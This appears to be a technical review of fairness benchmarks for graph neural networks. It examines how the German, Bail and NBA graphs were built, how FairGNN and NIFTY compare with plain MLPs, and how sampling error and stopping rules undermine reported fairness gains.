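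NBA's real links matter more for research on graphs. The original worry about GNNs was about people's tendency to connect with others like themselves, and a fair test of it needs connections that people made themselves. NBA can therefore show how human relationships affect predictions, at least for one small and unusual group of people, while the computed edges in German and Bail cannot.

A model can also predict the links themselves. Subramonian and colleagues trained GCNs to predict which players are connected, as a social network might do when it suggests accounts to follow. They showed that a common type of GCN tends to score a possible link between two members of the same group in proportion to the square root of the product of their within-group link counts. A pair with 100 and 25 such links would score about twice as high as a pair with 25 each, so well-connected people would attract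 even more links.

They then split the players into those aged 25 or under and those over 25, and compared the average scores for links with US and overseas players within each age group. The gap was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a penalty for unequal scores during training reduced it to almost zero, while the AUC stayed at about 75%. The original gap was tiny, so this is weak evidence that the penalty would help where the problem is serious. But the measure has a clear meaning, because a player whose links get lower scores would appear less often among the suggested accounts.

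### Do papers describe the data correctly?

Wang and colleagues call the NBA graph's sensitive attribute race. Dai and Wang used nationality, which is a poor substitute for race because both the US and overseas groups include Black and white players. A reader who accepts the label "race" would mistake a difference between US and overseas players for a racial one. Wang and colleagues also name gender as the sensitive attribute in the Pokec graphs, where Dai and Wang used region. Pokec profiles include gender, so Wang and colleagues may have run a different test from the one in the earlier paper.

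Liu and colleagues describe the attribute correctly, but they write that they connected players with similar on-court statistics and that the label comes from "career outcomes". Their own dataset summary lists salary as the label and gives 10,621 edges, the same number as in the Twitter graph, so they almost certainly used the standard graph and described it wrongly. The mistake matters because links based on similar statistics would make NBA another semi-synthetic graph, without the real connections that are the best reason to use it.

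Software documentation can be too brief to prevent such errors. The graph-learning library DIG describes NBA in one line as a dataset of on-court performance, salary and "social engagement". The description mentions neither nationality nor who is connected to whom, so a researcher who downloads the graph from DIG has to go back to Dai and Wang's paper to learn which groups a fairness gap compares.

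## Do the graph edges add any information?

The edges in German and Bail cannot add information, because Agarwal and colleagues computed them from the same records that the model already receives. They can still change its predictions. In German, the edges mostly join people of the same recorded gender but are almost unrelated to credit risk, so a network that averages over them has a far larger gender gap and is hardly more accurate. In Bail, the edges predict the label quite well, but a plain network that ignores them does better.

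### From a table to a graph

The construction has three steps. The first measures how far apart each pair of records is. Agarwal and colleagues name the Minkowski distance, which for two people u and v with n features is

d(u, v) = (|u₁ − v₁|ᵖ + … + |uₙ − vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the usual choice, this is straight-line distance. The second step converts distance to similarity as 1 / (1 + d), which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. The third step joins two people if their similarity reaches a set share of the maximum: 80% in German, 60% in Bail and 70% in the larger Credit graph. The maximum is probably each person's similarity to their own closest match, since the paper's wording is "all respective nodes".

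The formula printed in the paper is different: 1 / (1 + min{x_u, x_v}), where x_u and x_v are the two people's feature lists. This can't be right, because a minimum is not a distance. If loan size were the only feature, two clients who each borrowed 10 units would have a similarity of 1/11, the same as a client who borrowed 10 and one who borrowed 1,000. "Min" is most likely short for "Minkowski distance".

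The 80% rule links a client whose closest match is at distance m to everyone within a distance of 1.25m + 0.25. If the client has an exact match, the rule links them only to people who are nearly identical. But if an unusual client's closest match is at distance 8, the rule links them to everyone within 10.25, so a link doesn't guarantee that two people are alike.

Here is the procedure for four invented clients who differ only in the size of their loans, with distances in hundreds of marks:

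| Client | Loan (marks) | Closest match (similarity) | Others above 80% of that | Neighbours in the graph | Average loan after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | B (0.33) | none | B | 1,100 |
| B | 1,200 | C (0.50) | none | A, C, D | 1,375 |
| C | 1,300 | B (0.50) | none | B, D | 1,500 |
| D | 2,000 | C (0.13) | B (0.11) | B, C | 1,500 |

B qualifies for only one link by its own standard but ends up with three neighbours, because it also meets the standards of A and D. The last column shows the values after one round of the averaging that a GCN performs. D borrowed 700 marks more than C, but both have a value of 1,500 there, so a network given only the averages can't tell them apart.

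Agarwal and colleagues do not mention rescaling the features before measuring distances. If they left loan amounts in marks, a difference of a few hundred marks would outweigh every yes-or-no feature, and the graph would mainly connect people with loans of similar size.

### Three edge counts for one graph

Papers disagree about the number of edges partly because some counts include self-loops, which link each person to themselves. A computer usually stores a graph as a square grid with a row and a column for each person and a 1 wherever there is a link. Each link between two people appears twice, so the 21,742 edges that Qian and colleagues count in German produce 43,484 ones. Self-loops add another 1,000, and half of the resulting 44,484 is 22,242, the count by Agarwal and colleagues. The published averages of 44.48 neighbours in German and 34.04 in Bail also include self-loops, so people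 have about 43 and 33 neighbours on average, excluding themselves.

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a third count for German, 24,970, and lists 403,977 edges for Bail instead of 311,870. These numbers make sense if they count choices rather than pairs. The four clients above make five choices, but B and C choose each other, so there are only four pairs. On this reading, both people chose each other in 3,228 of German's linked pairs, or 15%. The rest are linked because one person's standard was looser than the other's. The counts for social networks support this reading. For Pokec-z, Dong and colleagues repeat the original paper's 882,765 edges, while Qian and colleagues count 617,958. The explanation doesn't work for Credit, where the benchmark's count is much lower than the others.

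### Repeating what the table already contains

Anyone with the German table can recompute the German graph. Once the whole table is known, the edges cannot improve the best possible estimate of who will repay:

P(label | table, edges) = P(label | table)

The Twitter links in the NBA graph are different, because nobody could work out who follows whom from points and rebounds.

Computed edges might still help when there are few labels to learn from. An MLP uses one row at a time, while a GNN also uses the rows of similar people, and averaging over those rows can smooth out noise in a single record. But a researcher could get the same benefit from the table, for example by adding columns with the averages for each client's closest matches, without calling the result a network of clients.

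Computed edges can also do harm that the table alone would not. According to the paper's notation, the features used to compute the distance include the sensitive attribute, so people with the same recorded gender are slightly closer to each other than they would otherwise be. If a bank deleted the gender column from its model but kept the edges, the model would still have some information about gender.

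### What FairGNN and NIFTY do with the edges

Dai and Wang designed FairGNN for data in which the sensitive attribute is known for only a few people (50 of the 403 players in their NBA experiments). It trains three networks together. The first predicts the label. The second estimates the missing sensitive attributes from the graph. The third, called the adversary, predicts each person's sensitive attribute from the numbers the first network computes for that person. Training rewards the first network for predicting labels accurately and for making the adversary's predictions inaccurate. An extra penalty applies if the label predictions rise or fall with the estimated attribute.

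Dai and Wang prove that if the first network fully defeats the adversary, ΔSP is zero, even when the estimated attributes contain errors. The proof assumes that the estimates are better than guesses and that their errors are unrelated to the first network's numbers. The estimates are better when people tend to link to others in their own group. On Pokec-z, the second network had an AUC of 80% using the links, compared with 69% for an MLP without them.

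NIFTY uses a different definition of fairness, counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to stay the same if only their sensitive attribute changes. During training, it makes altered copies of the graph by adding noise to some features, deleting about one link in a thousand and flipping the sensitive attribute. It then penalises differences between the network's internal representation of a person in the original graph and in the copies. Agarwal and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 60% and prediction accuracy a weight of 40%. They also rescaled the weights that the network applies to a person's own features, so that a small change in the features cannot have a large effect.

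NIFTY does well on its own measure, which is how often predictions change when the sensitive attribute is flipped, but the gaps between groups can still grow. Flipping the recorded gender in German changed the predictions for 21.4% of the test clients with an ordinary GCN and 1.1% with NIFTY. A model can pass this test by ignoring one column and relying on others that differ between the groups. When Agarwal and colleagues added NIFTY to GraphSAGE on Bail, the share of predictions that changed with race fell from 6.4% to 0.5%, while ΔSP rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points and ΔEO from 2.2 to 5.2.

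Flipping gender without recomputing the edges also leaves a person with neighbours selected partly by their original gender. Suppose a man's closest matches are a woman with the same loan and two men who each borrowed 100 marks more, with distances again in hundreds of marks and gender coded as 0 or 1. All three are at distance 1, so he has links to all of them. If the bank had recorded him as a woman, the woman would be an exact match with a similarity of 1. The two men would be at distance 1.41 and have a similarity of 0.41, too low for a link. They match each other exactly, so they would not link to him either. A graph computed from the changed record would link him only to the woman, but NIFTY keeps all three links.

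That objection applies if NIFTY changes one person's gender at a time, as its definition of fairness says. The description of the altered copies suggests that it flips everyone's gender at once. All the distances then stay the same and the edges are still correct, but the test measures what would happen if every man and woman in the data swapped codes, not how the bank would treat this client if he were a woman. How much either version matters depends on the scale of the features, because a gender difference of 1 hardly affects a distance dominated by loan amounts in marks.

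In the German data, the faulty gender column adds an odd twist: for 296 of the 1,000 clients, the flip corrects the record.

### A network without edges as the test

Qian and colleagues asked whether these graphs help at all by including an MLP, which many papers leave out. They compared it with a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY on all six graphs from the two 2021 papers. They searched over several settings for each model, used one rule to choose the final version of all four, since different rules can change the results, and averaged five runs. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔSP and ΔEO in points:

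| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 / 3.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 / 28.8 | 69.8 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 4.8 / 3.4 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 / 4.4 | 84.5 / 7.4 / 4.3 | 84.5 / 7.3 / 4.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 / 4.5 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 / 1.8 | 73.6 / 11.5 / 9.6 | 73.4 / 4.4 / 3.0 | 73.5 / 8.6 / 6.4 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 / 1.9 | 69.4 / 4.8 / 5.1 | 66.0 / 2.4 / 2.2 | 64.5 / 3.5 / 2.5 |
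| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 / 8.7 | 70.2 / 7.8 / 11.6 | 65.7 / 5.8 / 7.6 | 65.6 / 5.7 / 7.3 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 / 0.8 | 72.0 / 2.0 / 3.3 | 70.3 / 1.9 / 1.6 | 62.4 / 6.2 / 3.9 |

Three of the graphs, Bail, Credit and German, have computed edges. On Bail and Credit, the MLP is more than 3 points more accurate than the GCN and has a much smaller ΔSP. On German, the two are equally accurate, but the GCN's ΔSP is five times as large. A researcher who wants a fair and accurate model for any of these datasets would do well to start without the graph.

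Qian and colleagues write that on the computed graphs the MLP beats both fairness methods on every measure "by a significant margin", but in their table FairGNN has smaller fairness gaps than the MLP on German, and NIFTY has a smaller ΔSP there. They also conclude from all six graphs that graph-based methods tend to do worse than the MLP. That is true of the fairness methods on most graphs, but the plain GCN is more accurate than the MLP on all three graphs with real links, by 4.7 points on NBA, 4.2 on Pokec-z and 2.7 on Pokec-n.

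FairGNN's success on German is doubtful. Accepting every client gives an accuracy of 70.0%, an F1 score of 82.4% and no gap. FairGNN's accuracy is 69.8% and its F1 score 82.1%, so it may have small gaps mainly because it accepts almost everyone. Its AUC is only 62.5%, against 72.5% for the MLP. The MLP's ΔSP had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so five runs are too few to establish that FairGNN's gap is smaller.

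On Bail, FairGNN's results are practically the same as the GCN's. The adversary and the extra penalty made no visible difference.

On German, at least, more than one experiment has found a large gap for the GCN. Agarwal and colleagues found a ΔSP of 41.9 points, and Dong and colleagues found 32.4.

### Which people do the edges join?

Qian and colleagues also sorted the edges by the labels and groups of the two people they join. Adding up their categories gives the share of edges between people with the same label and the share between people in the same group. The table compares these with the shares expected if edges joined people at random:

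| Graph | Same label | Expected | Same group | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 58.6% | 58.0% | 80.4% (gender) | 57.2% |
| Bail | 77.5% | 53.1% | 52.2% (race) | 50.0% |
| Credit | 73.8% | 65.5% | 95.8% (age) | 83.7% |

(Two of the ten categories have the same heading in the paper, but the way the authors use them shows that one must be edges within the second group between people with different labels. Allowing for the fact that some people have more links than others moves the expected shares by about 2 points in German and Bail and up to 7 in Credit.)

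In German, the edges are almost random with respect to credit risk but strongly related to gender. A quarter of them join a "man" with good credit to a "man" with bad credit. Averaging over such edges makes good and bad credit risks harder to tell apart and the gender groups easier to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues give a condition for when averaging increases bias, and its value for this graph is roughly 12, far above the threshold of 1. The GCN's very large gap on German is therefore explained by how researchers drew the edges, and is not evidence that real relationships between bank clients would have the same effect.

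The faulty gender column mostly separates married men from single men. Edges may connect clients with the same value in this column so often because the two groups differ in age, housing and loan size, or because the distance calculation included the column itself.

Bail's edges, by contrast, are only slightly related to race. The same condition gives a value of about 0.2, so averaging should reduce bias. ΔEO is indeed no larger for the GCN than for the MLP. ΔSP is larger, at 7.4 points for the GCN against 0.8 for the MLP, but a perfect predictor would have almost exactly the same gap as the GCN, so this is weak evidence that the edges made the model less fair.

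The GCN is probably less accurate on Bail because averaging dilutes the person's own record, which is more informative than the neighbours' records. Qian and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to an even spread of edge types, which would make everyone's averages look alike. That explanation fits the data poorly, because 77.5% of edges join people with the same label.

Dong and colleagues' test of DeepWalk is a useful check because DeepWalk uses the edges and none of the features. It takes random walks along the edges and gives people similar coordinates if they often appear on the same walks. A simple model then predicts labels from the coordinates. On German, its AUC was 56.9%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. On Bail, it was 87.2%, higher than the 84.6% of a GCN that used both the edges and the features.

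This high figure is suspicious. Edges computed from a table cannot predict better than the table allows, and the North Carolina prison records gave an AUC of only 69% without the column that nearly reveals the label. If the Bail graph comes from those records, its edges were probably computed using that column and therefore leak the label.

The benchmark by Dong and colleagues covers ten fairness methods, compared with two in the earlier test, but it doesn't include an MLP. It finds that the methods with the best balance of accuracy and fairness are all based on GNNs, and attributes this to a natural advantage of GNNs. But the other methods in that comparison were built on DeepWalk, which doesn't use node features, so the GNNs' advantage could come entirely from the features. One of the DeepWalk methods, CrossWalk, had a ΔSP of only 0.4 points on German, but its AUC was 51.4%, so it had learned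 almost nothing that could produce a gap between groups.

### Rebuilding the graphs

The edges are a matter of choice, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues chose them differently. They linked each German client to the ten most similar others, using straight-line distance and 63 features instead of 27. They also replaced gender with age, which avoids the faulty column. Their count of 11,392 edges seems to include each pair twice, as their NBA count does, so this version has about 5,700 pairs, a quarter as many as the 2021 graph.

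In this graph, 59.7% of edges connect people with the same label, close to the 58% expected by chance, much as in the 2021 graph. But 74.6% connect people in the same age group, which is exactly the share random links would produce. Both graphs are called German Credit, but the 2021 graph contains a strong group signal for fairness methods to remove, while this one appears to contain none.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report that on German their methods had difficulty reducing bias without giving nearly everyone the same prediction, and that other fair graph methods had the same problem. They suggest the artificial graph may be the cause. The tabular data is probably part of the problem too, since even models without a graph barely beat accepting everyone.

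The edges of the COMPAS graph, which was built in the same way, look suspiciously informative. They join people with the same label 88.8% of the time, against about 50% by chance. Predicting whether someone was arrested again from their neighbours' labels would then be right almost nine times in ten, although models trained on this data are usually right about two times in three. The distances used to choose the edges may include a column recorded after the new arrest. Anyone who uses this graph should check which of ProPublica's columns went into its 410 features.

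The same 2026 experiments also compare graph methods with methods that use only the table, averaged over NBA, two reduced Pokec samples, German and COMPAS:

| Method | Uses edges? | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | no | 70.3% | 5.2 |
| Best new graph method | yes | 70.2% | 6.0 |
| XGBoost | no | 70.0% | 9.2 |
| FairGNN | yes | 68.0% | 5.2 |
| MLP | no | 67.4% | 8.5 |
| GCN | yes | 66.4% | 8.6 |
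| NIFTY | yes | 59.9% | 10.1 |

Reweighting is a technique from 2009 that gives some records more weight so that group and label are no longer related in the training data. It does as well as the best of the nine new graph methods, and the differences near the top of the table are much smaller than the margins of error.

These results also weaken the evidence that the real links add information. On the Pokec-n sample, XGBoost reached 70.7% accuracy without links, compared with 69.0% for the GCN and 62.3% for the MLP. A GCN may therefore beat an MLP only because the MLP made poor use of the tabular data. Future tests of whether edges matter should include a strong tabular method such as XGBoost.

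The evidence for NBA is mixed. The GCN in this comparison predicted low pay for every player, unlike the more successful GCNs in earlier papers. The best new graph method classified 75.2% of the test players correctly, and XGBoost 67.3%. The difference is 8 players out of 101, which suggests that the Twitter links help predict salaries but is too small to be conclusive.

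## How much of a reported fairness gain is noise?

On NBA and German Credit, most differences between fairness methods are smaller than the error that comes from testing on so few people. The main exception is the GCN's very large gap on the German graph, which several methods reduce. Papers rarely make the error from small test sets clear, because their margins of error usually show only how much results vary when researchers retrain the same model.

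### A gap that depends on 27 players

Dai and Wang tested their models on half of the NBA players, or about 201 people, of whom about 53 would be overseas players. If half of each group earns more than the median, the equal opportunity gap (ΔEO) compares about 27 highly paid overseas players with about 74 highly paid US players. Changing the prediction for one of these 27 overseas players moves the gap by about 3.7 percentage points.

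The standard error measures how far a result typically lies from the value that an unlimited number of similar people would give. For a difference between two groups' rates, it is roughly

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the rate of positive predictions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people compared. If a model finds 70% of the highly paid players, the standard error of ΔEO is √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/27 + 1/74)) = 0.103, or about 10 points. The usual 95% margin is twice as wide. A measured gap of 10 points in favour of US players is therefore compatible with a true gap of 30 points in their favour, or of 10 points in favour of overseas players.

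For German Credit, the single-run accuracies that Qian and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which fits a test set of 250 clients (69.2%, for example, is 173 of 250). About 50 of these would be good clients from the group of 310 that papers call women, and about 125 would be good clients from the other group. The table gives the standard errors in points, with Bail for comparison:

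| Test set | Gap | People compared | Assumed rate | Standard error | Average measured gap if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 201 players | ΔSP | 53 and 148 | 50% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| NBA, 201 players | ΔEO | 27 and 74 | 70% | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| German, 250 clients | ΔSP | 78 and 172 | 80% | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| German, 250 clients | ΔEO | 50 and 125 | 80% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Bail, 3,775 people (a fifth) | ΔSP | 1,863 and 1,912 | 35% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
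| Bail, 3,775 people (a fifth) | ΔEO | 772 and 649 | 80% | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The last column is above zero because both gaps are absolute values, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel when averaged. Suppose a model is perfectly fair, but one test set shows a 10-point gap in favour of US players and another shows a 10-point gap in favour of overseas players. The average of the signed gaps is zero, but the average ΔEO is 10. A model with no true gap has an average measured gap of about 0.8 standard errors. This bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With the NBA standard error, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 9 on average, and a true gap of 20 would appear as 20.

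This bias can make a useless fairness method look good. Suppose a model accepts 80% of good German clients in both groups, and a supposedly fairer version accepts 98% in both. Neither model has a true gap, but the average measured ΔEO falls from 5.3 points to 1.9 because the acceptance rates differ less by chance when nearly all good clients are accepted.

Researchers use NBA to argue that a method works in general, so the larger standard error is the right one. For a claim about only these 403 players, who are most of the league, the players are the whole population rather than a sample. The test set is then a random half of that population, and the standard error falls to about 7 points.

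### Why five runs don't solve the problem

Dai and Wang give the GCN's ΔEO on NBA as 17.8 ± 2.6, where 2.6 is the standard deviation over five runs. Runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights, all use the same test players, so their standard deviation is not a full margin of error for the gap. If several of the 27 highly paid overseas players happen to be hard to predict, all five models will probably get them wrong, and the gap will be large every time.

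The small spreads suggest that every run used the same test players. If each run had used a new random half of the players, ΔEO would have varied by about 7 points between runs. The spread for the GCN is only 2.6 points in the original paper and 1.5 in the 2024 retest by Qian and colleagues.

Averaging over five runs reduces the error from random seeds to about 1.2 points (2.6 divided by √5). Combining this with the sampling error of 10.3 points gives a total error of 10.4 points. Averaging over a hundred runs would reduce the total only to 10.3.

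Comparisons between two methods are somewhat more precise than this, because both are tested on the same players and some of the chance variation cancels out. The precision depends on how often their predictions differ. The standard error of the change in the gap is about 7 points if the predictions differ for one in ten highly paid players, and about 10 points if they differ for one in five.

In Dai and Wang's experiments, FairGNN reduced the GCN's ΔEO from 17.8 points to 1.2. This 16.6-point drop may well be real, though its exact size is very uncertain. The five earlier fairness methods in the same table had a ΔEO between 3.0 and 4.7 points. FairGNN beat the best of them by 1.8 points, which is half the change that a different prediction for one overseas player would make. Its higher accuracy, 71.1% against at most 66.0% for those methods, is a better argument for using it.

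### One model, three stopping rules

A neural network trains in rounds called epochs, and its accuracy and fairness change from one epoch to the next. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing which epoch's model to test. They normally base the choice on results from a validation set, a group of people left out of both training and the final test.

Qian and colleagues found that the two 2021 papers used three different rules to choose a training epoch. FairGNN's code discards epochs whose accuracy or AUC is below a preset limit and picks the fairest of the rest. NIFTY's code picks the epoch with the lowest validation loss. When the NIFTY paper tested FairGNN, it picked the epoch with the highest validation AUC. It therefore compared the two methods using different rules, neither of which was based on fairness.

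They then applied all three rules to NIFTY on German Credit:

| Rule | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest epoch above preset limits | 69.2% | 81.4% | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 80.3% | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 68.6% | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The first two rules give the same accuracy, but one gives three times the ΔSP of the other. A paper could report either ΔSP value and correctly call it NIFTY's result on German.

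The experiment is itself noisy. In a second version of it, in the paper's appendix, the three values of ΔSP are 1.67, 1.09 and 6.86, so the lowest-loss rule goes from worst to best. The results show that the choice of rule affects measured fairness, but they don't establish which rule gives the fairest models.

On NBA the effect is larger. FairGNN's accuracy was 69.0% under both of the first two rules, but its ΔEO was 1.0 under one and 16.3 under the other. That difference is almost as large as the whole improvement over a GCN in the original paper. The third rule selected the model that classed no player as highly paid, which therefore had no gap. On Pokec-z, a much larger graph, FairGNN's ΔSP stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 under all three rules.

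Qian and colleagues propose one rule for choosing an epoch, whatever the method. It takes the best validation accuracy, AUC and F1 that the model reached in any epoch, and keeps the epochs that reach at least 95% of all three. Among these, it selects the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. It then repeats the search with limits of 94%, 93% and so on down to 90%. As printed, the procedure continues to 90% even after it has found a suitable epoch, so the result is the fairest epoch within 10% of the best on all three measures.

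Using the same rule for every method removes one unfair difference between them, and this rule needs no limits set by hand for each dataset. But it has weaknesses on small data. A model that accepts every German client has an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82%, so it easily passes the limits on both. If it also ranks clients well, it can pass the third limit. Applying the rule would then select this model because it has no fairness gap.

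The other weakness is that the rule selects an epoch using a very noisy number. The validation set is a quarter of the NBA players and includes only about 13 highly paid overseas players, so the standard error of ΔEO is about 15 points. The epoch with the smallest validation gap may have that gap only by chance.

The NBA experiments may not have used a separate validation set; the code that splits the data would show whether they did. Qian and colleagues' single-run accuracies are consistent with a test set of 213 players. Training used another 100, and only about 318 players seem to have a known salary, which would leave about five for validation. Dai and Wang say that their validation and test sets don't overlap with the training data, but they don't say whether the two overlap with each other. If researchers chose the epoch with the smallest gap on the test players, the reported gaps would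 be too small. That would help explain how an MLP could have an average ΔEO of only 0.8 points on a test set where chance alone should produce about 8.

Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, measured how much stopping rules matter across a larger set of experiments. The study combined eight training methods, including ordinary training with no fairness step, with four types of GNN and three stopping rules. The rules chose the epoch with the best accuracy, the best F1, or the best mixture of accuracy, F1 and fairness. Sasaki then divided the variation in the results among the three choices. On Bail and Credit, these were the shares:

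| Result | Fairness method | Type of GNN | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 43.7% | 2.4% |
| ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |

The stopping rule hardly affects accuracy, so researchers may not notice how much it affects fairness. It affects ΔEO about four times as much as the fairness method does, which is what the papers are trying to compare.

### Do different papers get the same results?

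The GCN's ΔEO on NBA was 17.8 points in 2021 and 3.3 in 2024. If the published spreads were the only source of error, this 14.5-point difference would be more than ten standard errors, and the two teams would almost certainly have measured different things. But if the teams used different test players, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a difference of this size is unremarkable. If they used the same players, the settings or the stopping rule must explain it. In either case, the 2021 figure is poor evidence of how unfair a GCN is on this graph.

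Three benchmark studies tested some of the same methods on the graphs with computed edges. The table shows ΔSP in percentage points. Sasaki's figures are for GCN-based models chosen by accuracy.

| Graph and method | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 36.7 | 32.4 | – |
| German, FairGNN | 1.8 | 14.2 | – |
| German, NIFTY | 4.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Bail, GCN | 7.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
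| Bail, FairGNN | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Bail, NIFTY | 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Credit, GCN | 11.5 | 20.6 | 3.8 |
| Credit, FairGNN | 4.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Credit, NIFTY | 8.6 | 12.5 | 4.7 |

On German, both fairness methods reduce the GCN's gap in the first two benchmarks, but FairGNN does better in one and NIFTY in the other. On Bail, which has far more test data, the results for the GCN and FairGNN are within about a point of each other in all three benchmarks. One would hope for such consistency with more data, but it mainly shows that FairGNN makes little difference.

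Sampling error on Credit is only about 2 points, too small to explain why FairGNN cuts the gap by 18 points in one benchmark, 7 in another and not at all in a third. The results may differ because the papers used different versions of the graph.

Dong and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons of fairness methods. They tested ten methods on seven graphs, not including NBA, but with only three runs of each. Seven of the methods aim to treat groups equally. Of these seven, EDITS (0.18), NIFTY (0.26) and CrossWalk (0.35) have the smallest ΔSP on German. With only a thousand clients in the dataset, these differences are far too small to rank the methods.

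The published spreads for that benchmark are also puzzling. EDITS, which alters the data before training, has an average ΔSP of 0.18 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.78. That is impossible if the gaps are absolute, because three non-negative numbers that average 0.18 have a standard deviation of at most 0.31. The researchers may have averaged signed gaps, so that gaps in opposite directions offset each other. EDITS would then have had larger gaps in individual runs than its average suggests.

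They summarise their results by ranking the methods on each graph and averaging the ranks. Ranking makes this problem worse, because a lead of 0.08 points counts as much as a lead of 18. On Bail, four methods have a ΔSP between 7.4 and 7.9, so their order could easily change by chance.

Some gains are too large to be noise. FairVGNN, which hides features related to the sensitive attribute, has a ΔSP of 3.1 on German, compared with 32.4 for the ordinary GCN, and its AUC is only 2 points lower. Even with a standard error of 6 points, most of that 29-point reduction in ΔSP must be real. But FairVGNN is mostly removing a gap that the computed edges created.

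### What happens when researchers train 101 models?

So far, the training data has stayed the same. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how much predictions change when a model is trained on slightly different people. They set aside a test set and drew 101 random samples from the remaining records, allowing the same record to appear more than once in a sample. They trained a model on each sample and compared the models' predictions for every test person. They then repeated the procedure with ten different splits of training and test data.

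Their measure of agreement, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models give a person the same prediction. If B₀ of the B models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the person's prediction depends on which model the researcher uses. With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of people in the test set were close to 0.5, although the average gaps between racial groups were small, so a model can have a good fairness score even when its predictions for many individuals are close to random.

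To deal with this, they combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction for people whose self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 have to agree. They also tried a version in which each of the 101 models was itself a combination of many models, which leaves fewer people without a prediction. These are the results for logistic regression on COMPAS:

| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Single models, on average | 101 models combined | 101 combined models combined again |
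|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white defendants | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| White defendants | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| Gap (points) | 2.1 ± 1.8 | 3.0 ± 1.4 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |

Cooper and colleagues report that fairness metrics on German Credit were statistically equal across groups. They found the metrics nearly equal in almost every task, without using any fairness method, and conclude that variance undermines many published experiments.

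The evidence supports the warning about relying on a few models. The groups' error rates varied widely from one model to another, so a difference between one ordinary model and one "fair" model may be due to chance. But combining models did not itself make predictions on COMPAS fairer on average. The gap between groups was already about 2 points for the average single model, and it was slightly larger for the first combination.

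The combined models also make no prediction for the hardest cases. Their error rates cover only people for whom most models agreed, and a court would still have to decide about the others. If one group has more uncertain cases, its members will more often get no prediction, and the error rates won't reflect that difference.

These results do not contradict ProPublica's finding that the COMPAS score wrongly flagged Black non-reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. ProPublica examined a commercial score at a chosen cutoff. Cooper and colleagues trained their own models and flagged far fewer people, so a small gap in their models does not show that COMPAS had a small gap.

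On German Credit, failing to find a difference between the groups is weak evidence that there is none. The file has only 109 bad clients in the group of 310 and 191 in the other group. Even if each of them appeared in a test set once, the standard error for the gap in the share of bad clients wrongly accepted would be about 6 points, so a difference of several points could go undetected.

The study also compared error rates rather than the overall rates of positive predictions that ΔSP measures, and it did not test graph neural networks. Its results therefore can't be used to dismiss the GCN's gap of more than 30 points on the German graph as noise.

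### Choices made before and after training

Researchers must also decide how to prepare the data and whom to include in the fairness score. In the Bank Marketing experiment by Simson, Fabris and Kern, different ways of preparing one dataset changed the fairness ranking of 13 models almost completely. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) studies such decisions on US census data, where the task is to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance.

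They listed nine design decisions, such as whether to drop small racial groups, how to divide ages into bands and which type of model to use. Each decision has two to five options, which gives 61,440 combinations. They call the approach a multiverse analysis, a term from psychology, because it examines the results of all the combinations instead of just the one a researcher happened to choose.

In a second analysis, Simson and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only how they scored its fairness. They could compare each racial group separately or combine all minorities, include or exclude groups that were missing from the training data, and use the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as only people in Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens. These choices produced up to 28 fairness scores for one model, and the scores varied widely. They warn that someone could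 use this freedom to make a discriminatory model look fair, which they call fairness hacking.

Reporting only the most favourable result can distort the literature even if nobody cheats. Suppose a new method has no effect, so it beats the baseline half the time by chance. If researchers try five independent ways of preparing the data and report the best result, the method will appear to beat the baseline 97% of the time. Real choices overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the bias would still favour the new method.

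Unequal tuning has a similar effect, because a method with more combinations of settings to try has more chances to get a small fairness gap by luck. The settings that Qian and colleagues list allow 54 combinations for the GCN and 288 for FairGNN, which has two extra settings with four options each.

### What would it take to separate two methods?

The most useful change would be to publish every model's prediction for every test person, along with the division into training, validation and test data. Anyone could then calculate how uncertain the difference between two methods is. Here is an invented example for the good clients in a German test set:

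| | Group of 50 | Group of 125 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A accepts | 40 (80.0%) | 112 (89.6%) | 9.6 points |
| Method B accepts | 44 (88.0%) | 113 (90.4%) | 2.4 points |

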